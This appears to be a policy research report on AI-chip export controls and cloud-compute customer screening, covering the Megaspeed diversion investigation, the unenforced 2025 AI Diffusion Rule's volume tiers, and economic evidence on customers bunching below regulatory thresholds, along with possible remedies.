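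Financial News' *U.S. Department of Commerce Moves to Block Circumvention Exports* (2026) reports that, under BIS's guidance of 31 May, overseas affiliates of Chinese companies also need a licence, so a local address is weak reassurance. The five countries singled out in the November rule are another country-based signal.

Signs of large-scale training are useful mainly when they contradict what the customer declared. Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so a university running a weather model could trigger an alarm. Citing a RAND analysis, Ansari also writes that customer checks depend on information about identity and intent rather than on compute thresholds, which supports combining volume with other signals.

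### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a chip buyer that some reports call Singaporean and others Chinese, is a useful test of these signs. It bought its own chips and ran a cloud business, so its case is more relevant to checks by chip sellers than to checks on cloud customers. But a cloud provider would look for many of the same signs.

The official record is fairly short. The Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed the investigation in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026). According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, US agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list.

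Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that police suspected false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over those declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues.

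In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company.

The claim that Megaspeed's chips reached China therefore remains a suspicion. Megaspeed denies it and says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). But Malaysia says it never cleared the company (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026).

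### Which sign would have shown first

Most of the warning signs come from journalists rather than from official findings.

| Sign | When someone could have seen it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New company that split from a Chinese firm | 2023 | Press reports |
| Very large orders for such a young company | First big purchases | Press reports |
| Unclear owner | First ownership check | Reporters in October 2025 |
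| More chips than its data centres seemed able to hold | After delivery | Press account of US officials' concerns |

World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* summarizes a New York Times investigation that found Megaspeed split from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips. US Senator Cotton (2025) instead called 7Road a government-owned cloud company in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. A provider scoring Megaspeed on ownership would have had to decide which account to believe.

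Cheong and Lim (2025), in *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, tried to find the Singaporean man behind Megaspeed. His investment firm's address was a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the firm. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found two employees at Megaspeed's office on a weekday. A seller could easily have made either visit before the first sale.

The size of Megaspeed's orders for such a new company would probably have been the first sign worth acting on. Its age and Chinese origins were visible earlier, but plenty of legitimate companies share them. At the price that Megaspeed's later import records imply, $2 billion buys about 45,000 chips, a remarkable number for a company in its first couple of years. Tom's Hardware describes a comparison of the chips with data-centre space, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that some of the chips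 were elsewhere. But nobody could make that comparison until the chips had arrived.

All three scoring designs would have flagged a buyer this large, so Megaspeed can't show which one works best. Its fit with the red flags is also weaker evidence than it looks, because BIS wrote the flags after opening the Megaspeed case and in response to diversion schemes it had already identified.

Suppliers would also have had to act on a high score. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia said it had stopped all sales. Nvidia also undercounted the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed by 50,000. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, so a score that gave credit for that status would have made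 it look safer.

### False alarms when true cases are rare

Suppose a provider scores 10,000 customers, ten of whom are hiding their identity or purpose. Suppose the score flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which would be very good for a test of this kind. It would flag nine true cases and about 500 innocent customers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged customers would be true cases. At $6,290 for an ordinary review, reviewing every flagged customer would cost about $3.2 million, or $355,000 for each true case.

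Scoring only large customers helps if the dishonest ones tend to be large. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 customers exceed a volume threshold. If five of the ten dishonest customers are among them, about 15% of flags will be correct. If only one is, the figure falls to 3.5%, and the provider never scores the other nine.

Requiring two signs instead of one seems to help much more. If the signs were independent and each had the error rates above, only 25 innocent customers would show both, along with about eight of the ten dishonest ones. Nearly a quarter of the flags would be correct.

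But the signs often occur together for innocent reasons. A new start-up may have a poor website, a virtual office and an order that looks far too big for its staff. If half of the innocent customers with one sign also have the other, the provider would wrongly flag about 250 customers, and only about 3% of flags would be correct. The provider should therefore count signs that come from being a young company as one sign. Unrelated evidence, such as a false statement about the owner, is worth more.

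With error rates like these, a flag can justify a few more questions but not a refusal.

### Discrimination by nationality

A country factor can outweigh everything else about a customer. If the university in the example moved to a country with 5 points, its weighted score would rise from 5 to 10, passing the laboratory's 8. It would also score higher with the multiplier, by 16 to 15. Its staff and research would not change, and it would still rent only one chip for every 250 the laboratory rents.

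Export law treats companies differently depending on where their headquarters and ultimate parent are, so a provider has to check both locations. It can do so separately, apply the legal rule, and leave them out of the score. Otherwise a customer could pass the legal test and still be penalized in the score for its location.

Individuals' nationality is harder to justify as a factor. Egan and Heim would collect it for key staff and owners, which helps a provider match a name against a sanctions list. But the fact that a Toronto company's founder was born in China isn't evidence that anyone in China controls it. Giving the founder points for nationality would mostly harm honest people, and a dishonest owner could hire a nominee with a different passport.

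Removing nationality doesn't remove all the bias. One of BIS's flags covers suspicious differences between the English and non-English versions of a company's website, and a company that publishes only in English can never trigger it. Providers should compare false-alarm rates between countries and drop any flag that mainly catches innocent foreign companies.

### Scores that customers can't contest

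Customers need to know the reasons for a score to contest it. If a start-up loses access to chips because its owner doesn't appear in the company register, it can send the missing document, but only if the provider tells it more than its score of 17. A provider that uses an additive score can give reasons fairly easily by listing the points for each factor. A machine-learning model might be more accurate, but the provider may be unable to explain its result.

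Providers have a fair reason not to publish every detail of their scoring. If customers knew that a virtual office counted three points against them, a dishonest one would rent a desk to avoid the penalty. A sensible compromise would be to publish the factors, share the exact weights only with an outside auditor, and tell each customer which facts led to the review. Someone who didn't make the first decision could then consider any reply from the customer.

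Government lists can create the same difficulty on a larger scale. BIS can add companies to the Entity List without prior notice. The November listing included Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Bot Mutiny, citing news reports, describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said it would use all legal avenues and that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. If a provider's software copies the list into its score, Apex can't fix the problem by appealing to the provider.

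### Outcome data that would validate a score

To test a score, researchers need to know which customers broke the rules. There are few such cases, and most involve smuggled hardware rather than rented compute. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists alleged schemes involving $160 million of chips and $510 million of servers.

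Charges are only allegations, so penalties are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China. But a list of penalties omits smugglers who weren't caught. It may also make the red flags look more accurate than they are, because investigators who use these flags to choose whom to investigate will mostly find offenders who show them.

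Providers could reduce that bias by reviewing a random sample of customers with low scores. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no dishonest ones, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 low-scoring customers were dishonest, provided the reviews reliably caught dishonesty. At $6,290 each, the reviews would cost about $19 million, so several providers would probably have to share the work. A cheaper test would use invented companies with known owners, much as Findley and colleagues did with banks. That would measure how often the score flags a company with a hidden owner, but not how many real customers have one.

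The provider should set the weights before the test and record each case as a confirmed violation, cleared or unresolved. Megaspeed would count as unresolved for now. After two years, researchers could compare the 500 highest-scoring customers with the 500 largest. If both groups contained about the same number of confirmed violations, volume alone would be the better test, because it costs less to run and is much easier for a customer to check.

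## What the 2025 US chip-quantity tiers showed

The most detailed government attempt to sort buyers by volume is a US chip export rule that officials never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and limits that depended on where the buyer was based and how much computing power it wanted. The Bureau wanted worldwide coverage partly because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the existing controls didn't cover.

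Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country still faced a presumption of denial. The volume limits applied to everyone else, including buyers in India, Brazil and Poland. A company's headquarters and ultimate parent mattered as well as its location, so a Brazilian firm's office in Berlin was not treated as a German company.

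### The ladder

The table converts the limits into H100s. Most of the limits are within a few chips of a round number, which suggests that officials counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.

| Step | Limit in TPP | H100s | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Chips one corporate group received under the exception |
| Country allocation | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in a country without validated status |
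| Country allocation with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | The same |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One company's chips in one country |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total in any one country | Depends on the company | One company's chips outside the United States and the 18 allies |

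The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets the conditions for the lowest tier. The buyer had to certify that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year from all sellers combined. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping, and to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. A buyer that used up its allowance had to tell BIS. Sales through distributors didn't qualify.

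According to the rule's preamble, the buyer also had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the regulation itself omits this requirement. A buyer that had already received 1,600 H100s could have ordered another 1,600 and truthfully signed the certificate, even though the order would have broken the limit.

The allowance also reset each January, regardless of how many chips the buyer already owned. A company that bought the full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 could have built up about 5,100 H100s without a licence. Even one year's allowance of 1,700 would reach 10^25 FLOP in under six months at 40% utilization.

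Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until a country's licences reached its allocation, and then refuse further applications. A country could get up to double its allocation if its government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. Each application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, and the licence would generally last a year.

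The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) uses an invented company, ABC, to explain which chips counted against a country's allocation. While ABC had no validated status, its licensed chips counted against the host country's allocation. Once it became a national validated end user, it had an allocation separate from the country's. Orders under the low-volume exception did not count against the country's allocation either, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The bureau planned to publish each country's running total on a dashboard.

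The rule described the allocations as limits on installed chips, so broken or resold chips were supposed to drop out of the count. But BIS planned to track progress toward the limits by adding up the TPP it had licensed. Validated companies had to report lost or failed chips, but it is unclear how BIS would have learned about a failed chip owned by anyone else.

### The validated end-user programs

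Each authorization under the national program gave a company its own limit in one country, so a company building in several countries needed several authorizations. The limit rose every quarter through 2026. BIS set it to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Its eightfold rise in two years is about 2.8-fold a year, slower than the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler reported, though longer training runs could explain some of the difference.

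The universal program was for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. With one authorization, a company could build data centres anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

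Both programs had demanding security conditions. A company had to:

- meet a US government security standard for cloud systems, known as FedRAMP High, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year
- vet anyone with unescorted access to the data centre
- have no windows in the main server areas, and use either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time
- stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by companies from D:5 countries
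- report twice a year how many chips it had at each site.

Applicants for the national program also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

### One buyer, from 1,000 chips to 50,000

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a Chilean data-centre company called Rowan bought 1,000 H100s in 2025. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so Rowan needs no licence. It has to buy directly from the exporter and sign the certificate. If all the chips go in one shipment, the exporter must notify BIS beforehand.

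In 2026 Rowan wants 9,000 more chips. The exporter applies for a licence and attaches the purchase order. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval, and the order uses 18% of Chile's allocation.

In 2027 Rowan orders another 40,000 chips, which would bring its total to 50,000. This order uses 80% of the allocation. If nobody else in Chile has a licence, the order fits, but only 924 more H100s can be licensed there until the end of the year. If another Chilean company already has a licence for 2,000, Rowan's order is about 1,100 chips too large.

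Rowan could avoid the country limit by becoming a national validated end user, which would let it own up to 320,000 H100s in Chile. It would have to meet the security conditions and give BIS a list of its current and potential customers. Chile's government might also have to reach an arrangement with the United States, because one part of the rule makes this a condition of eligibility while another treats it as optional. It is unclear from BIS's example of company ABC whether Rowan's first 9,000 licensed chips would stop counting against Chile's limit.

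A Japanese competitor could use the universal program instead, but to place 50,000 H100s in Chile under the 7% limit, it would need the equivalent of at least 714,000 H100s worldwide.

With 50,000 H100s at 40% utilization, Rowan could perform 10^26 operations in about 59 days. The same rule restricted exports of the trained parameters of closed models that took more operations than that to train. The chip limits alone would therefore not have stopped Rowan from training a model that BIS considered sensitive. BIS separately barred validated companies from training such models outside the United States and the allies without permission.

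### The industry's objections and the government's defence

Chip and AI executives opposed the rule before it came out, and European Union officials feared it would limit their access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded 67 public comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), or SIA, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for a "significant rethink". Its members stood to lose sales, but many of its complaints are about counting and would matter for any volume rule. The government's defence comes from the White House fact sheet and the rule's preamble, which came out before the comments and so answer only some of them.

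SIA objected that every country on the volume ladder got the same allocation, regardless of its needs. It compared Luxembourg, where 50,000 chips would be about one for every 14 people, with India, where they would be about one for every 29,000. BIS said that uniform limits would reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status, which explains why there were limits but not why they had to be equal.

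Another complaint was that a single large cloud company could use up a country's allocation, as Rowan nearly does. SIA expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors. The purchase-order requirement and the one-year licences would have made this harder. Large cloud companies could also have joined the universal program, whose chips did not count towards the country's allocation.

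But SIA argued that the universal program would create a "global oligopoly", and the 7% limit gives that view some support. A company with 10,000 H100s could place only 700 in Chile, fewer than half the number an ordinary Chilean buyer could receive each year without a licence.

SIA also warned that the presumption in BIS's foundry rule could cause the same chip to be counted against several countries as factories made and packaged it. This problem seems smaller than SIA suggested, because the AI Diffusion Rule exempted shipments to private companies for development, production or storage. However, SIA pointed out that the exemption did not cover repair or refurbishment. It also noted that a foundry that could not rely on a designer's specifications might be unable to calculate a chip's TPP.

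SIA argued that the low-volume limit was already out of date because the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. The limit partly adjusts for this because it is measured in TPP. If chips become four times as fast, it allows about 425 chips instead of 1,700, but the same total computing power. SIA's objection is stronger if ordinary customers need more computing power each year, since BIS scheduled increases for national validated end users but not for small buyers.

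SIA complained that the list of 18 allies left out more than twenty NATO members, including Poland and Czechia, though it actually left out 19. BIS said it had picked countries with measures against diversion and an environment that would help companies use AI in ways that served shared security interests, but it did not explain why particular NATO members fell short.

The two sides also disagreed about how many ordinary sales the rule would affect. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough not to need a licence, particularly those from universities and medical institutions. SIA said the controls covered a vast range of ordinary computing products, whatever their use. Both could be right because a sale that needed no licence still involved a certificate. BIS expected only about 800 more filings, which seems low for a worldwide requirement with that much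 paperwork.

### Eighteen months on the books

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department began to rescind it, and the under secretary in charge of BIS told officials not to enforce it (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

The text stayed in the regulations because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not yet published the formal notice, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the security conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access rule, and confirmed that the rescinded rule "has never been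 enforced".

The chip-quantity tiers therefore provide no evidence about compliance. Nobody knows whether buyers would have reported their totals honestly, whether exporters would have spotted false certificates, or whether BIS could have kept the country totals up to date. SIA doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system.

Some records of voluntary use may exist, because BIS let companies use the exceptions and authorizations as soon as it published the rule, and the Census Bureau created codes for them in its export-filing system. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* covers the low-volume exception, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* covers the validated end-user programs. The government could publish the number of filings under each code. A high count would show that exporters could handle the paperwork, but not that buyers stayed within limits that officials were not enforcing.

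### Owners and renters

Even if fully enforced, the chip-quantity tiers would have revealed little about cloud customers, because each owner's tier depended on how many chips it was shipped. Rowan would be in the same tier whether it rented all 50,000 chips to one customer or ten each to 5,000 customers. A customer who rented 5,000 chips from each of ten companies would not be in any tier. National validated end users had to send BIS a customer list every six months, but the rule did not require them to report how much compute each customer used.

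A few provisions did apply to renters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer based outside the United States and the 18 allies wanted to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. Validated companies could not rent chips to those customers for such training without BIS's permission, though they could rent them out for inference. These provisions amounted to a single compute threshold for certain foreign customers, with no lower tiers.

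The drafting may still be useful for a cloud rule. BIS published limits up to three years ahead, and doing the same in a cloud rule would help customers on long contracts know when they would face closer checks. BIS also gave each corporate group a single low-volume allowance, so a company could not get another by creating a subsidiary.

The low-volume certificate also suggests a simple way to add up use across providers. A customer placing a large order could declare how many accelerator-hours its group had rented elsewhere, so providers would not have to share sales figures with competitors. Customers could understate the total, so an auditor would need to compare a sample of declarations with other providers' bills.

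## Would customers stay just below the line?

A customer that reports its use honestly can still avoid the closer checks by staying just below the tier boundary. Economists use the term "bunching" for an excess of firms or transactions just below a legal threshold. They have found it in tax returns, company payrolls and stock-market filings, so some cloud customers would probably stay just below the boundary too. The number would depend on how much trouble the checks cause and how easily customers can cut or postpone their work.

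### How economists measure bunching

To detect bunching, a researcher has to estimate what the distribution would look like without a threshold. For compute, that would mean counting customers in narrow bands of use, leaving out the bands near the threshold, fitting a smooth curve to the rest and extending it across the gap. Bunching shows up as more customers than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

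Suppose 540 customers, the higher estimate for an evenly spread market, use more than 10^25 FLOP in a year. The curve would then predict about 60 customers within 10% below the line and about 50 within 10% above it. If providers instead counted 85 below and 30 above, roughly 25 customers would seem to have limited their use to stay below the line. A count of 60 typically varies by about eight by chance, so chance would be unlikely to explain 25 extra customers.

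How customers respond depends on whether the burden jumps at the line or grows gradually above it. In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) distinguishes notches, where the level of people's budget constraint jumps at a threshold, from kinks, where only its slope changes. A single tier boundary is a notch, because one more accelerator-hour triggers the entire review. A small fee on each hour above the boundary would create a kink.

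In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied its rate to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for the self-employed rose by 2.5 percentage points, so someone who earned one more rupee owed about 7,500 rupees more in tax. Self-employed people bunched sharply below every line, and more of them did so where the jump was bigger.

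A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule on which tax rose gradually past each line. Bunching disappeared at nearly all the old lines. The new kinks produced little or none, even though extra income above them was taxed at between 20% and 60%.

Many people didn't react even to the notches. Just above a line, a person could take home more money by earning less, yet 50–80% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners in that range stayed there. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many of the others didn't understand the rules. A larger share of large cloud customers would probably react, because they watch their bills closely and Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% would show them how near the line they were.

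### How firms and depositors stay below

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which larger firms are steadily rarer. They used this as the expected distribution and found too many firms with about 46 to 49 workers and too few with 50 to about 59.

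They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. At the 50th worker, the cost jumps by much less than that, about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or roughly €6,700. An ordinary enhanced review would cost about the same, at the $6,290 assumed earlier. But the French cost recurs every year and grows with each extra worker, and a firm with 50 workers is far smaller than a customer spending $21 million on chips.

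Some French firms got more work out of their existing staff. Annual hours per worker were about 3.6% higher just below the threshold, and investment per worker was also higher there. A limit on the number of chips would encourage a similar response, since a customer could rent fewer chips for longer. Splitting companies into subsidiaries does not explain most of the French pattern, because independent firms show it too. The pattern is weaker when Garicano and colleagues treat each group's subsidiaries as one firm, which suggests that some owners did split their businesses.

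US stock-market rules are a closer comparison in one respect, because firms can change the measured amount without changing their business. Several Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) examined three thresholds, using the distribution of firms in years when each threshold was not in force as the expected distribution. The table shows the largest firm that would find it worthwhile to shrink its float to each threshold.

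| Threshold | Float the firm would otherwise have | Reduction needed | Annual cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $27 million | 7% | $26,000 |
| $75 million | $95 million | 21% | $122,000 |
| $700 million | $838 million | 16% | $713,000 |

These firms mostly paid more to shareholders and borrowed to replace the money, with no clear change in their operations. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when the SEC measures float, but not in the next one. The cost estimates depend on assumptions about how much the extra debt hurts a firm, so they are less certain than the bunching.

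*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds only modest bunching at $75 million, mostly from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. Ewens and colleagues used 2003 to 2007 for that threshold, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. *Estimating Firms' Responses* also notes that bunching alone isn't enough to estimate the cost of complying, because nobody observes what firms spend on managing their float. In tax research, *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that the amount of bunching alone does not show how responsive people are. A count of cloud customers below a boundary would have the same limitation.

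People who split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 US reporting limit give up even less than these firms, since they still deposit all their money. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to do this, or attempt it, to evade the report. According to FindLaw's page of the same title, the maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person also breaks another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

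The limit was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers from both parties wanted the Treasury to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The law against splitting deposits shows that Congress took the practice seriously, but not how common it is. Banks don't automatically report smaller deposits, so the reports can't show how many people stop just below the limit.

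### What it would cost a compute customer

A training run is harder to divide than cash because splitting it between providers slows it down. The comparison with cash deposits fits separate experiments and inference better.

Trimming or delaying a run is much easier than splitting it. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance 2.7-fold a year, a customer planning to exceed the boundary by 10% could train an equally good model just below it by waiting about five weeks. This assumes the customer can use new methods as soon as they appear.

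Under a rolling limit, a customer might stay below the line without cutting total compute, by spreading a run over more days. A run of 1.1 million accelerator-hours in 90 days would cross a limit of one million hours in any 90-day period. Spread evenly over 100 days, the same run would use only 990,000 hours in any such period.

The $6,290 price of a review would give customers little reason to do either, since it adds only 0.03% to the $21 million cost of a 10^25-FLOP run. Waiting for the review is far more expensive. If 3,250 H100s sat idle for 20 days, the customer would lose about $4.6 million of computing at $2.95 per GPU-hour, or 22% of the cost of the run. A customer could justify trimming a lot of work to avoid that loss.

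Providers could therefore prevent much of the bunching by honest customers if they finished reviews before the chips were due. Faster reviews would not help with a customer that wants to hide its owners. That customer may stay well below the boundary, so reviewers who focused on customers within a few percent of it would probably find mostly honest companies that had trimmed their projects. In France, the firms just below 50 workers were unusually productive, which fits the idea that many were healthy businesses limiting their size.

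The remote-access rule creates a much stronger incentive to stay below the line than a review would, because BIS may refuse a data centre the licence it needs to serve covered customers with more than 758 H100s. At eight chips per machine, the most that fits under the limit is 94 machines, or 752 chips. If bunching appears anywhere in cloud computing soon, it will probably be there. The chip-quantity tiers of 2025 offer no comparison because they were never enforced.

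### Signs of bunching in training compute

Developers already have a reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models is too imprecise to show whether they do, since an estimate based on benchmark scores could easily put a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 × 10^25.

Bunching below 10^25 should leave a gap just above it. The list has five models there, but small errors could have moved any of them across the line. At 10^26, the list has only two models, too few to fit a useful curve.

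Rounding could also be mistaken for bunching. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in whole thousands, and Kleven and Waseem had to separate this rounding from responses to tax thresholds, which were also round numbers. Estimates of training compute are also often rounded. Cloud customers rent chips in groups of eight and often order clusters in standard sizes, so their compute use would peak at certain volumes even without a rule.

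Providers' records of accelerator-hours would allow a much better test, especially if they covered the years before and after a rule took effect. With the line at 10^25 FLOP, a year of pooled records might be enough to detect a strong response. At 10^26, the higher estimate of 50 customers implies only about six within 10% below the line, so a few extra could easily be due to chance.

### Remedies and their costs

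With a single boundary at 10^25 FLOP, 540 ordinary reviews would cost $3.4 million a year. The table shows the estimated added cost of some changes, assuming the same wage rates and an evenly spread market. The five-hour check uses only a manager's time, and the random reviews are ordinary 50-hour reviews.

| Change | Extra reviews a year | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour check for customers between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP | 4,900 | $2.9 million |
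| Review that starts at half the boundary and lengthens steadily to 50 hours at the boundary | 540 | $1.3 million |
| Random reviews of 5% of customers between half the boundary and the boundary | 27 | $170,000 |
| Random reviews of 5% of customers between a twentieth of the boundary and the boundary | 520 | $3.3 million |

Increasing the checks in several small steps would weaken the incentive to stay below each line, but customers could still bunch just below every one. Self-employed Pakistanis bunched below tax thresholds even where the rate rose by only half a percentage point. Confirming early who owns each company would at least help the provider add up a group's compute use.

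The evidence better supports duties that grow with use, since Pakistan's tax kinks, where only the marginal rate changed, produced almost no bunching. As a customer's use grew, a provider could check more of its key staff, ask for more evidence of its purpose, or require more frequent reports. Ownership checks can't grow this way, because a provider can't partly verify an owner. They still need a fixed starting point, perhaps the customer's first request for accelerators. A sliding scale would also be harder to explain to customers and to audit.

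Random reviews take little work if they cover only customers near the boundary, but a 5% chance of review would hardly change an honest customer's plans. They are more useful against customers who split a project among several accounts. If a customer used 20 accounts and each had a 5% chance of review, the provider would have a 64% chance of reviewing at least one. But each account might use only a twentieth of the boundary's compute, and sampling customers that small takes nearly as much work as reviewing everyone above the boundary. The reviewer would also have to notice that the account was connected to the other 19.

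The chance of review could instead rise with compute use until it was nearly 100% at the boundary, so that crossing it made little difference. Providers would then review many more ordinary companies. They would also need to record each random draw, because otherwise staff could choose customers by nationality and claim the selection was random.

A regulator could also keep the boundary secret. Customers then couldn't aim to stay just below it, but they couldn't plan for a review either, and Egan and Heim's warnings would reveal the boundary. Customers would probably work out the rough level anyway by comparing who had been reviewed.

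A temporary lower line might be more practical. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that required money-services businesses in parts of the US southwest border region to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more between March and September 2026. A regulator that suspected splitting could similarly lower a compute line for six months. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP for everyone would bring in about 4,900 more customers, so the order would have to cover a narrow group to keep the cost down.

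Look-back rules, which base a firm's status on more than one period, mainly stop firms from moving in and out of a category. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes one for listed companies. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), a company would enter or leave the top category only after meeting the relevant threshold for two years in a row. The SEC would also measure float over 10 trading days instead of one, which should make float harder to manipulate.

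A two-year wait would be far too slow for a 90-day training run. It might not prevent bunching either, because firms bunched below the old $25 million threshold even though it had a two-year condition. A cloud rule could instead move customers up as soon as they crossed the boundary, then keep them in the higher tier until they had stayed below it for 12 months. That way, customers couldn't escape the checks by pausing between projects. But crossing once would bring at least a year of extra monitoring, which gives customers near the boundary more reason to stay below it.

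An anti-avoidance clause would let the provider treat divided work as one project if the customer split it to avoid the checks. The clause could reasonably follow the law on cash deposits, but it should not penalize customers for shrinking a training run, since a smaller run usually produces a less worrying model.

The main difficulty would be proving purpose. A company that uses two providers to get a better price can look like one that is hiding a large project, so investigators would need emails, contracts or witnesses. Honest companies might also pay for legal advice before placing ordinary orders. The clause could protect any customer that had told each provider its group's total use, including what it rented elsewhere, since such a customer isn't splitting its orders to hide the total.
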